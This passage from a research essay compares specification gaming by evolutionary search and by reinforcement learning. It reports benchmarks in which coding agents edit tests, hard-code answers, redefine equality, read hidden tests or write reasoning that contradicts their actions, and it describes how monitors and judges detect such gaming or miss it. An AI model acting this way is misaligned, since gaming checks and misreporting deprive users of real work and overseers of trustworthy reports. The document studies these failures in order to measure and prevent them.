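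In a related case from 2019, which *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes to Singh, success was judged by a neural network trained to distinguish pictures of a finished task from other pictures. A robot arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved into a peculiar position that the network rated as a success with 100% probability, though the object wasn't on the marker. The training pictures had included no failures of that kind. A person looking at the scene would have noticed the failure immediately, whereas the person watching the hand through its camera didn't notice that one.

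### Two exploits in Q*bert

Q*bert is an arcade game in which the player hops between platforms, avoids enemies and completes one level after another. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s, which they call canonical, on Q*bert and seven other Atari games. Unlike the evolution strategies described earlier, it uses only the best 50 of the 798 noisy copies in each round for the update and gives the highest-ranked copies the most weight. For comparison, they reimplemented the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues.

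The canonical strategy found two unusual ways to score. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent does this over and over.

The second exploit begins after the agent has completed the first level. The agent hops between platforms, seemingly at random, the platforms start to blink, and the game doesn't advance to the next level. The score then rises very quickly, reaching nearly a million points within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. Lehman and colleagues report that the bug was previously unknown, even to the game's original developers, although the developers had worked on a different version.

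The two published accounts of the first exploit differ, although Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life with each jump but earns enough points from the enemy's death to win a new one. Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug prevents the game from counting the jump as a lost life. In the first account the agent follows the rules and the flaw is in using the score as the objective, whereas in the second the flaw is in the game's code. The same video could therefore go under either of the first two headings used above.

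Scores varied widely between runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained each strategy three times and tested each resulting network in 30 games. The table gives the average scores and how long training would have taken on 800 processors.

| Run | Canonical, 1 hour | Canonical, 5 hours | Salimans type, 1 hour | Salimans type, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
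| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

After five hours, the best canonical run had an average score about 50 times that of the worst, with the same settings. Even the best network didn't exploit the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. The standard deviation of its scores was 433,050, considerably more than the average. If the 22 low scores were around 10,000, the other eight games must have averaged about 960,000.

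An exploit that failed in three games out of four could still spread because each copy played only once per round. Copies for which the bug worked would rank at the top, even though most repeat attempts would fail. As in the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, the size of the score hardly mattered. The top copy contributed about 8% of the total weight whether it scored a million points or one point more than the second.

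### Had reinforcement learning missed the bug?

Earlier agents had apparently not learned to exploit the bug. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 points. An agent that triggered the bug in even one game out of ten would have averaged close to 100,000, so an agent that had learned the exploit would have been hard to overlook. The published scores would not show whether an agent had triggered the bug once or twice during training without learning to repeat it.

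Several differences in method could explain the gap. Reinforcement learning experiments on Atari sometimes clip rewards, so that a large reward counts no more than a small one, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip them. They think this is why their agents pursued high-value targets, sometimes at the expense of the main aim of the game. In Space Invaders, for instance, the best agent hit every mother ship that appeared. Clipping would have weakened the incentive to exploit the blinking platforms, but it wouldn't have removed it if the points arrived in many separate rewards.

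Their episodes also continued after the agent lost a life, to allow strategies that span several lives. An agent whose training episodes end at the first death can't learn to benefit from dying repeatedly. This difference in episode length could explain the jumping exploit but not the blinking platforms, which don't require a death.

Delay may have mattered more for the second exploit. The agent has to complete a level in a particular way before the bug yields any points, so reinforcement learning methods that discount later rewards would give the bug less weight than the canonical strategy does. The canonical runs were also long. None of the three averaged above 8,000 after one hour, so the exploit probably appeared later.

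The difference in the table may simply be due to luck, though all of these explanations are plausible. The two evolution strategies had six runs between them under nearly identical conditions, and only one ended with a network that exploited the bug. If a reinforcement learning run had the same one-in-six chance, ten runs would all miss it about 16% of the time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained no reinforcement learning agent with unclipped rewards, multi-life episodes and the same amount of play, so their results can't separate the effect of the algorithm from those of the set-up and luck. They conclude from watching the agents play that evolution strategies behave quite differently from reinforcement learning, but for Q*bert the evidence for that is a single run.

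### How the cases reached the collections

The Q*bert paper is unusual in reporting the runs that didn't find the exploit. Most entries in the collections describe a success and leave out how many attempts preceded it. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 stories they published describe legitimate solutions that surprised the experimenters, or behaviour that resembled something in nature, rather than exploits.

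"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" explains why researchers had published so few of these cases before. An exploit usually gets in the way of the question an experiment was meant to answer, so the researcher fixes the bug and starts again. The eventual paper describes the successful experiment as if it were the only one. Surprise is also subjective, and many scientists consider it out of place in a paper. These habits hide exploits, so the true number must be higher than the published one. But nobody reports the simulator bugs that a search never found, which makes exploits look more inevitable than they are.

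Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. They have long experience but haven't measured this. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprises, but admit that the survey would still rely on self-reports.

Krakovna's list, by contrast, includes behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor, according to Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, which holds a copy of the list's home page. Anyone can submit a case through a form. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, says a burst of attention brought in a number of new submissions. The number of entries and the quality of their evidence therefore depend partly on publicity. Some entries cite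 peer-reviewed papers, while others rely on a video or a tweet.

Of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, about 25 involve evolutionary search, about 30 involve reinforcement learning, and seven involve neither. The division is approximate because not every entry makes clear which algorithm was used. For example, one simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The list puts it under "evolved creatures", but Krakovna and colleagues describe it only as an agent exploiting a simulator bug.

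It is unclear when Krakovna last updated the list. The most recent work in the copy dates from 2021, and the home page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows no revision date. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020. AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* puts the number at over 70. Krakovna calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, but adds that telling gaming from a failure of ability takes judgement with language models.

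One well-documented case is enough to establish that a kind of search can exploit a kind of flaw, and the collections contain many such cases for both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the split of 25 evolutionary entries to 30 for reinforcement learning which does it more often, because nobody has counted the experiments run in each field. The evolutionary total also depends heavily on a single project, as 14 of the 25 entries credit the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Without their call for anecdotes, the list might have suggested that gaming was mainly a problem of reinforcement learning.

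The tasks differ as well. In six entries, an agent exploited a reward model or classifier trained on examples or human feedback, and all six agents used reinforcement learning. Sims scored his evolved creatures by their speed, and Feldt scored his evolved programs by simulated stress, so neither search had a learned model to exploit. The difference therefore may not mean that evolution is less prone to this kind of exploit.

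## How gaming is detected and counted

Collections of exploits can't show how often a search games its reward. Measuring that rate requires a test for gaming and a count of the cases in which gaming could have happened. Some tests need only the finished behaviour, so they work for any kind of search. Others need a candidate that a person can read, or a system that writes down its reasoning.

### Hidden scores and held-out tests

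The most direct test is to compare the proxy reward with a hidden score, which measures the intended objective and is not used in the search. For the brick-stacking arm, a simulator routine could compute this score by checking whether one brick rests on the other when the episode ends. If the proxy reward rises during training while the hidden score falls, the search is gaming the proxy. The test works the same way for a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy or PPO. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), a set of small test environments, includes a hidden score.

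A hidden score misses any failing that its author didn't foresee. It also stops being hidden once someone uses it to choose among results. For example, a researcher who trains twenty policies and publishes the one with the best hidden score has selected on that score by hand.

The sign of gaming is a high proxy reward together with a low hidden score. A low hidden score alone isn't proof, because an untrained robot arm also scores low. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward, but the subtraction makes sense only if both use the same scale. Subtracting a return of 25 points for holding a brick in the air from a 10% rate of finished stacks gives a meaningless number.

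Software tests avoid the problem of scale because pass rates on visible and held-out tests are both percentages. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code) 30 tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately. The held-out tests combine features that the written specification already requires, such as joining tables and grouping rows in one database query. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

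Nearly all the agents got almost full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and held-out test scores as gaming, which seems too strong. An agent that implements joining and grouping in good faith but fails to make them work together also gets a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps in these experiments, as one would expect if the gap partly measured lack of skill. Held-out tests can show that a visible score overstates a program's quality, but not whether gaming or lack of skill is the cause.

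The experiment also varied the search method used with the agent. One method, a tree search called AIDE, expands the highest-scoring program and explores several branches. Another refines a single program step by step, and a third does the same but keeps the best version so far. No method consistently produced the largest gap. With Claude Code as the agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. With Codex, it was largest when the search kept the best version so far, and with OpenCode, it was largest under tree search.

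Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked held-out tests against human review in *EvilGenie*. They took 154 hard programming-contest problems, withheld 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), and let agents edit everything else, including the visible tests. On the 145 problems whose tests were sound, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced six programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two of the six were honest attempts. Three other programs passed every test, including the held-out ones, with heuristics that didn't solve the problem in general. The agent also hard-coded answers to particular tests into three programs. Two of those still failed the visible tests, so comparing pass rates on visible and held-out tests would not have flagged them.

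### Patches that passed the tests

Some of the earliest measured rates of gaming in evolutionary search come from automated program repair. GenProg, the system that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, was also tested in a much larger trial on 105 defects in real C programs. Its developers reported patches for 55.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Only 18 of the 55 defects had a patch that gave the right output on the test inputs. Patches for the other defects had passed because some test scripts relied on weak signals, such as whether the program exited normally. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 18 defects. Most of the patches that did give the right output simply deleted functionality.

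Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for at least as many defects as GenProg did, and correct patches for at least as many. This suggests that the gaming had little to do with evolution, because the test suites accepted deletions and a far simpler search could find them.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran two repair tools on bugs in small programs written by students: GenProg, which evolves patches, and TrpAutoRepair, which searches for them at random. They then judged the patches with a held-out, independent test suite. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. If the program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Fuller test suites led to better patches. The students' own fixes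 also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

Coding agents have since taken over much of this work. They read a bug report, edit the code and run the tests in a loop, whereas GenProg recombined existing lines and saw only test results. These agents can also game their evaluations. Gabor and colleagues mention that on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real bug reports, some agents found the fix by looking at later versions of the code.

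### Tasks that only cheating can pass

A failure on held-out tests can be an honest mistake or a sign of gaming, and it can be hard to tell which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It is built from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and SWE-bench.

1. A language model rewrites the tests so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version it changes one expected answer, so a test that f(2) equals 4 might become a test that f(2) equals 5. In the "conflicting" version it adds the wrong test and keeps the right one.
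2. For SWE-bench, the researchers run the original human fix and an empty change against the new tests, and drop the task if either passes. This left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench supplied another 103, without this check because it lacks standard solutions.
3. The agent reads the task, with instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. It can submit up to ten times and sees which tests failed.
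4. Any pass counts as cheating, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Agents edited tests, wrote special cases for particular inputs, counted calls so that they could return a different answer when the same input was repeated, and redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

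On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but only 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. When agents could flag a task for human help and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

Gabor and colleagues object that a user would arguably want a wrong test corrected, even if the model was told not to change it. Their benchmark contains nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers. GPT-5 hard-coded test answers on four of these and Claude Sonnet 4 on three. On ImpossibleBench's contest problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. The difference is uncertain because their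 benchmark has only nine such problems.

Impossible tasks can also test evolutionary search, but there they show whether the search can exploit a flaw. GenProg never reads a specification, so it has no instruction to ignore. If someone made one of its tests wrong, a pass would show that the search can fit a wrong test. The same is true of a reinforcement learner that receives only a reward. For simulated robots, the impossible task could be to reach a goal behind a solid wall. Any robot that reached the goal would have exploited the physics, as the wall-climbing robots in NERO did, and the share of runs that succeeded would measure how readily each kind of search finds such a bug.

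### Rates for current models

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids tasks that look impossible, because an agent may treat them as broken and try to repair them. Instead, each task contains a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file contains a pointer to the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating. Some of the tasks look solvable by honest work but aren't. In one of these, the agent has to count jigsaw pieces by eye, and the checker rejects the correct count.

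Across ten categories, the average rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. As with ImpossibleBench, the prompt affected the results. The table gives each model's average score, in per cent, with and without a sentence added to the task.

| Added sentence | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 | 74.9 |
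| A request for the agent's own work | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 | 79.6 |
| A plain ban on cheating | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 | 58.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 look equally prone to cheating when no sentence is added, but quite different when either sentence is. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter as much. Muse Spark cheated on 41.6% of tasks in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one (excluding one category that doesn't use a harness). But *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found no comparable effect when it reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a shared harness.

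The measured rate of gaming can be very different on a benchmark that isn't designed to provoke it. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models plan experiments, used a model to check every run for gaming and flagged none of the official submissions from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. The paper attributes this partly to prompts and tasks designed to limit gaming. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0% on this benchmark and 47% on the other, so the rate depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

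### Reading the candidate

People can also detect gaming by watching the behaviour. Krcah understood his pole-kicking creatures when he watched them move, and a video of a policy can reveal gaming whichever algorithm trained it. However, watching doesn't scale to a population of a thousand, and a person who has only the camera's view can be fooled by the same behaviour that earns an undeserved reward. An evolved or trained neural network offers little to inspect besides its behaviour, but a person or a language model can read a program line by line.

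On the sound problems in *EvilGenie*, which call for only short contest programs, GPT-5 as a judge caught every known case of gaming and flagged one honest program. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on transcripts that ImpossibleBench had already shown to be cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where changes spread over many files. In one case, Claude Opus 4 accepted an agent's claim that its change preserved "backward compatibility", although the change did the opposite of what the task required.

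False alarms matter most when gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR found that GPT-5 had gamed 18 of 789 attempts, and they report that METR's automated judge misclassifies 4.6% of honest attempts and 16.7% of gamed ones. If a judge with those error rates screened the 789 attempts, it would correctly flag about 15 of the 18 gamed ones and wrongly flag about 35 honest ones. About 70% of its flags would be wrong, and it would flag nearly three times as many attempts as were actually gamed.

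Human review of flagged cases removes false alarms but can't find the cases the judge missed. *TasteVal* reviewed its flags, but its judge ran on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, so any blind spot the judge shared with the model it was judging would go unnoticed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses fixed rules to search a log of every command and file access for signs of an exploit. To check for both kinds of error, Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't, and found three false alarms and no misses. The rules could still miss a new kind of exploit.

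Thaman scores correctness separately, by recomputing the answer where the agent has no access. A run can therefore be both correct and exploitative. For example, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, and this run would have passed under a hidden score based only on the answer.

### Reading the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for plans to cheat. In Thaman's experiments, 72% of the runs with an exploit contained an explicit rationale for it, often presented as ordinary problem-solving. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss roughly the other 28%.

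All five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found that the models often didn't reason about the cheating in writing, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) reports. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, because they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

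An agent's written reasoning can also be misleading. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment by its manager. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them with its next command. *BAITBENCH* compared 552 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt stressed valid results. The stricter prompt reduced the number of gamed runs from 337 to 309. Among pairs gamed under both prompts, the share of runs in which the agent acknowledged that the shortcut was invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the stricter prompt. A monitor that relied on such admissions would therefore have recorded an increase in gaming when it had actually fallen.

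Classic evolutionary search and the training of robot policies produce no written reasoning. An evolutionary run can keep a record of ancestry, which shows which mutation introduced an exploit but not a purpose behind it. When a language model writes the mutations, its comments on each change can be read, but an exploit that builds up over several changes may not appear in any comment. If a system checks these comments during the search and rejects the mutations it flags, selection will favour exploits that the check misses.

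### Scoring an attempt that cheated

After detecting a cheating attempt, an evaluator still has to decide what score to give it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, its trial submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests.

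| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it understates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures what the model gets credit for if nobody checks. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but they weren't, because excluding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The suite already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on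 software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

The same choice can change which search algorithm wins a comparison. In the Q*bert experiment, one of the three canonical runs owed its score to the bug. If the exploit counts as success, the canonical strategy averages 95,017 points after five hours, against 7,383 for the Salimans type. If the exploiting run is excluded, the canonical strategy averages 10,905 and still wins. If that run is scored as zero, it averages 7,270 and narrowly loses. Three runs are too few to support any of these conclusions.

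### The choice of denominator

Turning a count of gamed cases into a rate requires a denominator, and evolutionary search offers more possible denominators than reinforcement learning does. This table uses invented numbers for a genetic algorithm and PPO, each trained ten times on the same proxy reward. Each genetic run ends with 100 surviving candidates, and each PPO run ends with a single policy. A hidden score identifies the candidates and policies that game the proxy.

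| Rate (invented numbers) | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end with at least one gaming candidate | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Surviving candidates that game | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Runs whose top-scoring candidate games | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The genetic algorithm games more than twice as often as PPO when gaming is counted per run, but only a fifth as often when it is counted per surviving candidate. When only the top-scoring candidate is counted, the genetic algorithm again games more often than PPO, but by a smaller margin. PPO's rate is the same under all three methods because each run has only one policy to count. If the researcher had saved 100 versions of each policy during training, PPO would also have three different rates.

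Counting the runs that produce an exploit shows whether a search can find one. For someone who plans to use a single result, it is more useful to count how often the top-scoring candidate is an exploit, since that is probably the one they would pick. The rate per survivor matters if people will use the whole population, for example as a library of gaits. It is a poor measure of the risk in picking the winner, because a few exploits among hundreds of legitimate candidates may hold the top places.

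Published rates of gaming by language models depend on similar choices. In *EvilGenie*, 4.2% of all Claude Sonnet 4's programs for the sound problems passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. The rate rises to 8.7% when only programs that passed the visible tests are counted. Gabor and colleagues couldn't tell which way Anthropic, the model's developer, had calculated a similar figure of its own. The definition of gaming matters even more. GPT-5, used as a judge, marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as gaming under a strict definition, and 25.3% when rules of thumb also counted as gaming.

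Repeated attempts can raise the measured rate of gaming even when a model's behaviour doesn't change. CheatBench counts most tasks once per episode, but counts a software task as gamed if any recorded attempt cheats. A model that cheats on 10% of attempts would cheat at least once in five attempts 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Rates also depend on the denominator. GenProg's two correctly repaired defects are 11% of those with a passing patch, 4% of those its developers reported as repaired, and 2% of the benchmark.

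Averages hide the worst cases. In *SpecBench*, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that only one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. These large gaps matter more to a team that runs an agent on hundreds of projects, and so encounters them regularly, than to a team that runs it once.

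### What a fair comparison must match

To compare how often a genetic algorithm and PPO game a reward, researchers would need to use the same task, proxy reward and hidden score for both, and calculate both rates with the same denominator. The comparison could still go wrong in several ways.

The number of evaluations has to match. If each candidate has an independent chance p of being an exploit, a search that tries n candidates finds at least one with probability

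1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a one in 100,000 chance of being an exploit, a search that tries 10,000 candidates finds one about 10% of the time, and a search that tries a million almost always does. Real searches don't draw candidates independently, but trying more candidates still makes finding an exploit more likely. Evolution strategies often use more episodes than policy gradients, so they could look more prone to gaming merely because they tried more candidates. Evaluation counts are hard to compare when one method scores whole episodes and the other learns from every step, so a study should report both episodes and steps.

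A comparison of algorithms also has to match the proxy reward they reached. An algorithm with a mediocre score may show little gaming only because it never reached the scores at which gaming becomes advantageous. In another invented example, PPO ends with a proxy reward of 95 and a hidden score of 60, and the genetic algorithm ends with 80 and 70. PPO has the larger final gap between the two scores. If its hidden score was 75 when its proxy reward passed 80, however, it gamed less than the genetic algorithm at equal reward, and its gap widened only as it continued to optimize.

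Researchers usually can't compare two algorithms at the same number of evaluations and the same proxy reward at once, because one algorithm learns faster. They can record both scores throughout training and compare the curves twice, at equal numbers of evaluations and at equal proxy reward. If the two comparisons disagree, the difference in gaming comes at least partly from the speed of the search.

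Differences in tuning effort are easier to overlook. A team that knows PPO well may try fifty settings for it and run the genetic algorithm with its defaults. Choosing settings by proxy reward favours those that find exploits, so the algorithm with more tuning gets more chances to game. Using the hidden score instead would favour settings that don't exploit the proxy, but it would also leak information about that score into the search. Each algorithm should get the same number of tuning trials, judged only by proxy reward, and the hidden score should stay unused until the end. Prompts also count as settings. Zhong and colleagues tuned theirs to minimise cheating, so their main results describe models under unusually careful instructions.

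Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on worked examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. Because the models differ in all of their later training, reinforcement learning alone may not explain the gap. A comparison of GRPO with an evolution strategy would have to start both from the same model and change only the update rule, with the same KL penalty for both or none for either.

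Finally, a study needs enough seeds, meaning independent runs with different random numbers. If none of ten runs finds an exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 60 runs of each algorithm, and the Q*bert experiment had three. Giving both algorithms the same tasks and starting conditions and comparing them pair by pair, as *BAITBENCH* did with its prompts, can reduce the number of runs needed. A large population does not make up for having few runs. The 1,000 survivors in the invented table come from ten runs, and survivors of the same run may all descend from one ancestor, so for estimating how often the algorithm games, they are closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

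## Which parts of a reward each kind of search responds to

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, trained robots on the same reward with two algorithms, PPO and the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues (usually called OpenAI-ES), and then checked separately what the trained robots were doing. The robots were five walkers in the PyBullet physics simulator: Hopper (three motorised joints), HalfCheetah and Walker2D (six each), Ant (eight) and Humanoid (seventeen). Each had to travel towards a target. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and, except for HalfCheetah, ended early if the robot fell.

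PyBullet's designers wrote its reward function with reinforcement learning in mind. It adds up six terms at every step.

| Term | Weight for Humanoid | Weight for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the target | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus for staying upright | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity cost (motor effort times joint speed) | −8.5 | −2.0 |
| Stall cost (motor effort squared) | −0.425 | −0.1 |
| Joints at their limits | −0.1 | −0.1 |
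| Falling | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Each algorithm trained each robot ten times, for 50 million steps per run. Pagliuca and colleagues also measured how many metres the robots travelled towards the target. This distance works as a hidden score because it excludes the bonus and the penalties, which the designers had added only to help the robots learn to walk.

### Robots that stood still

OpenAI-ES earned more reward than PPO on every robot except Humanoid, but its robots walked towards the target much worse than PPO's. In most OpenAI-ES runs, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant settled into a posture they could hold without moving. Humanoid moved in place to delay falling.

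A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode collects 1,000 points from the upright bonus and loses few points for using its motors. On four of the five robots, OpenAI-ES's policies earned more reward than PPO's but covered less distance, which is the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards. On Humanoid, OpenAI-ES did worse than PPO on both measures, so it had simply learned less.

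Standing still may not earn the highest possible reward. A robot that walks without falling gets the same bonus plus a reward for progress, though it also gets a larger electricity penalty. The evolution strategy can get stuck as long as standing still earns more than the clumsy walking it has found so far.

Pagliuca and colleagues then designed new rewards for OpenAI-ES by watching what went wrong and adding terms.

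| Robot | Reward that worked for OpenAI-ES | Problem with simpler versions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2D | Speed only | None |
| HalfCheetah | Speed, and −0.1 for each joint at its limit | Some runs left joints unused |
| Ant | The same, with an upright bonus of 0.01 and a stall cost weighted −0.01 | Some robots slid forward and fell, or stayed still |
| Humanoid | Six terms, including a bonus of 0.75 and penalties for forcing joints past their limits and for facing away from the target | Robots made physically impossible leaps |

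Humanoid leapt by exploiting the simulator. Its motors pushed the joints past their limits for several steps, and the simulator applied an opposing force to correct them. The motors then reversed, so both forces acted in the same direction and launched the robot towards the target at high speed, after which it fell over. The reward at that point favoured speed and didn't penalise the trick, so a short burst increased the reward.

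PPO did much worse with these new rewards than with the original ones on every robot except Humanoid. Hopper and Walker2D never started to improve. HalfCheetah and Ant improved at first, then got worse in both reward and distance. Humanoid may have been the exception because its new reward still had a large upright bonus. The other robots' rewards had a bonus of 0.01 or none, and Pagliuca and colleagues found that PPO needs a large one to get started.

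They reasonably conclude that a reward suited to one kind of search may not suit the other, but the two failures differed. OpenAI-ES gamed PPO's reward by scoring well without walking, whereas PPO learned poorly from OpenAI-ES's rewards and neither scored well nor walked. Reporting only distance would have made the two failures look alike.

PPO may also have done worse because it ran with default settings on rewards that the researchers had revised for the competing method. Settings can greatly affect results in these tasks. In a separate set of OpenAI-ES runs on Humanoid, the average reward was 1,867 with a population of 500 and 181 with a population of 200, for the same total number of steps. Some tuning might therefore have prevented PPO's failure on the new rewards.

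### Four algorithms with and without the bonus

The 2019 experiment changed several reward terms at once. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) isolated the upright bonus by training robots with and without it. The study also added two more reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, which both learn from stored past experience. SAC also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The results for Hopper and Walker2D, from ten runs per condition, were as follows.

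| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Travels further |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | Travels further |
| SAC | Walks in most runs | Travels about as far on average, with less variation between runs |

A third task, Bipedal Hardcore, puts a two-legged robot on rough ground. All four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it. The bonus thus seems to help algorithms that can't otherwise learn to walk and hinder those that can. Milano and Nolfi suspect that the same is true of individual SAC runs, with the bonus helping those that would otherwise have failed and hindering the rest.

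These results suggest that no single reward suits all reinforcement learning algorithms. Without the bonus, SAC did adequately on robots that PPO couldn't get to walk even a few steps. On Bipedal Hardcore, the bonus reduced the distance covered by every algorithm, so evolution isn't the only kind of search that can respond badly to it.

Milano and Nolfi argue that comparing algorithms can be useless unless researchers tune the reward to each one. This seems right for comparing ability, but it would defeat the purpose of comparing gaming, because tuning the reward removes the loopholes the study is meant to count. If Pagliuca and colleagues had tested OpenAI-ES only with rewards tuned for it, they would have reported good walkers and never seen the robots that stood still. They tested every algorithm with every reward, which makes both comparisons possible.

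### Noisy actions or discounting?

Pagliuca and colleagues suggest that action noise explains why the same bonus taught PPO's robots to walk but left those of OpenAI-ES standing still. PPO's action noise is large early in training, so its robots can't hold a fixed posture and have to learn to balance before they can learn anything else. This makes a reward for balance useful. OpenAI-ES's actions have almost no noise, so its robots can walk without first learning to recover from constant disturbances, but they can also stand perfectly still.

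TD3 doesn't fit this explanation very well. Milano and Nolfi describe its policy as deterministic, yet it needed the bonus, much as PPO did. TD3 normally adds some noise while it gathers experience, so it isn't a clear counterexample. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the algorithms must also differ in how well they explore.

They also trained OpenAI-ES with different amounts of action noise. A little noise improved the results on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. Noise as strong as PPO's made the results worse on all three. Adding noise to an evolution strategy evidently doesn't turn it into PPO, but counting how many robots keep standing still under the bonus as the noise increases would test the explanation more directly.

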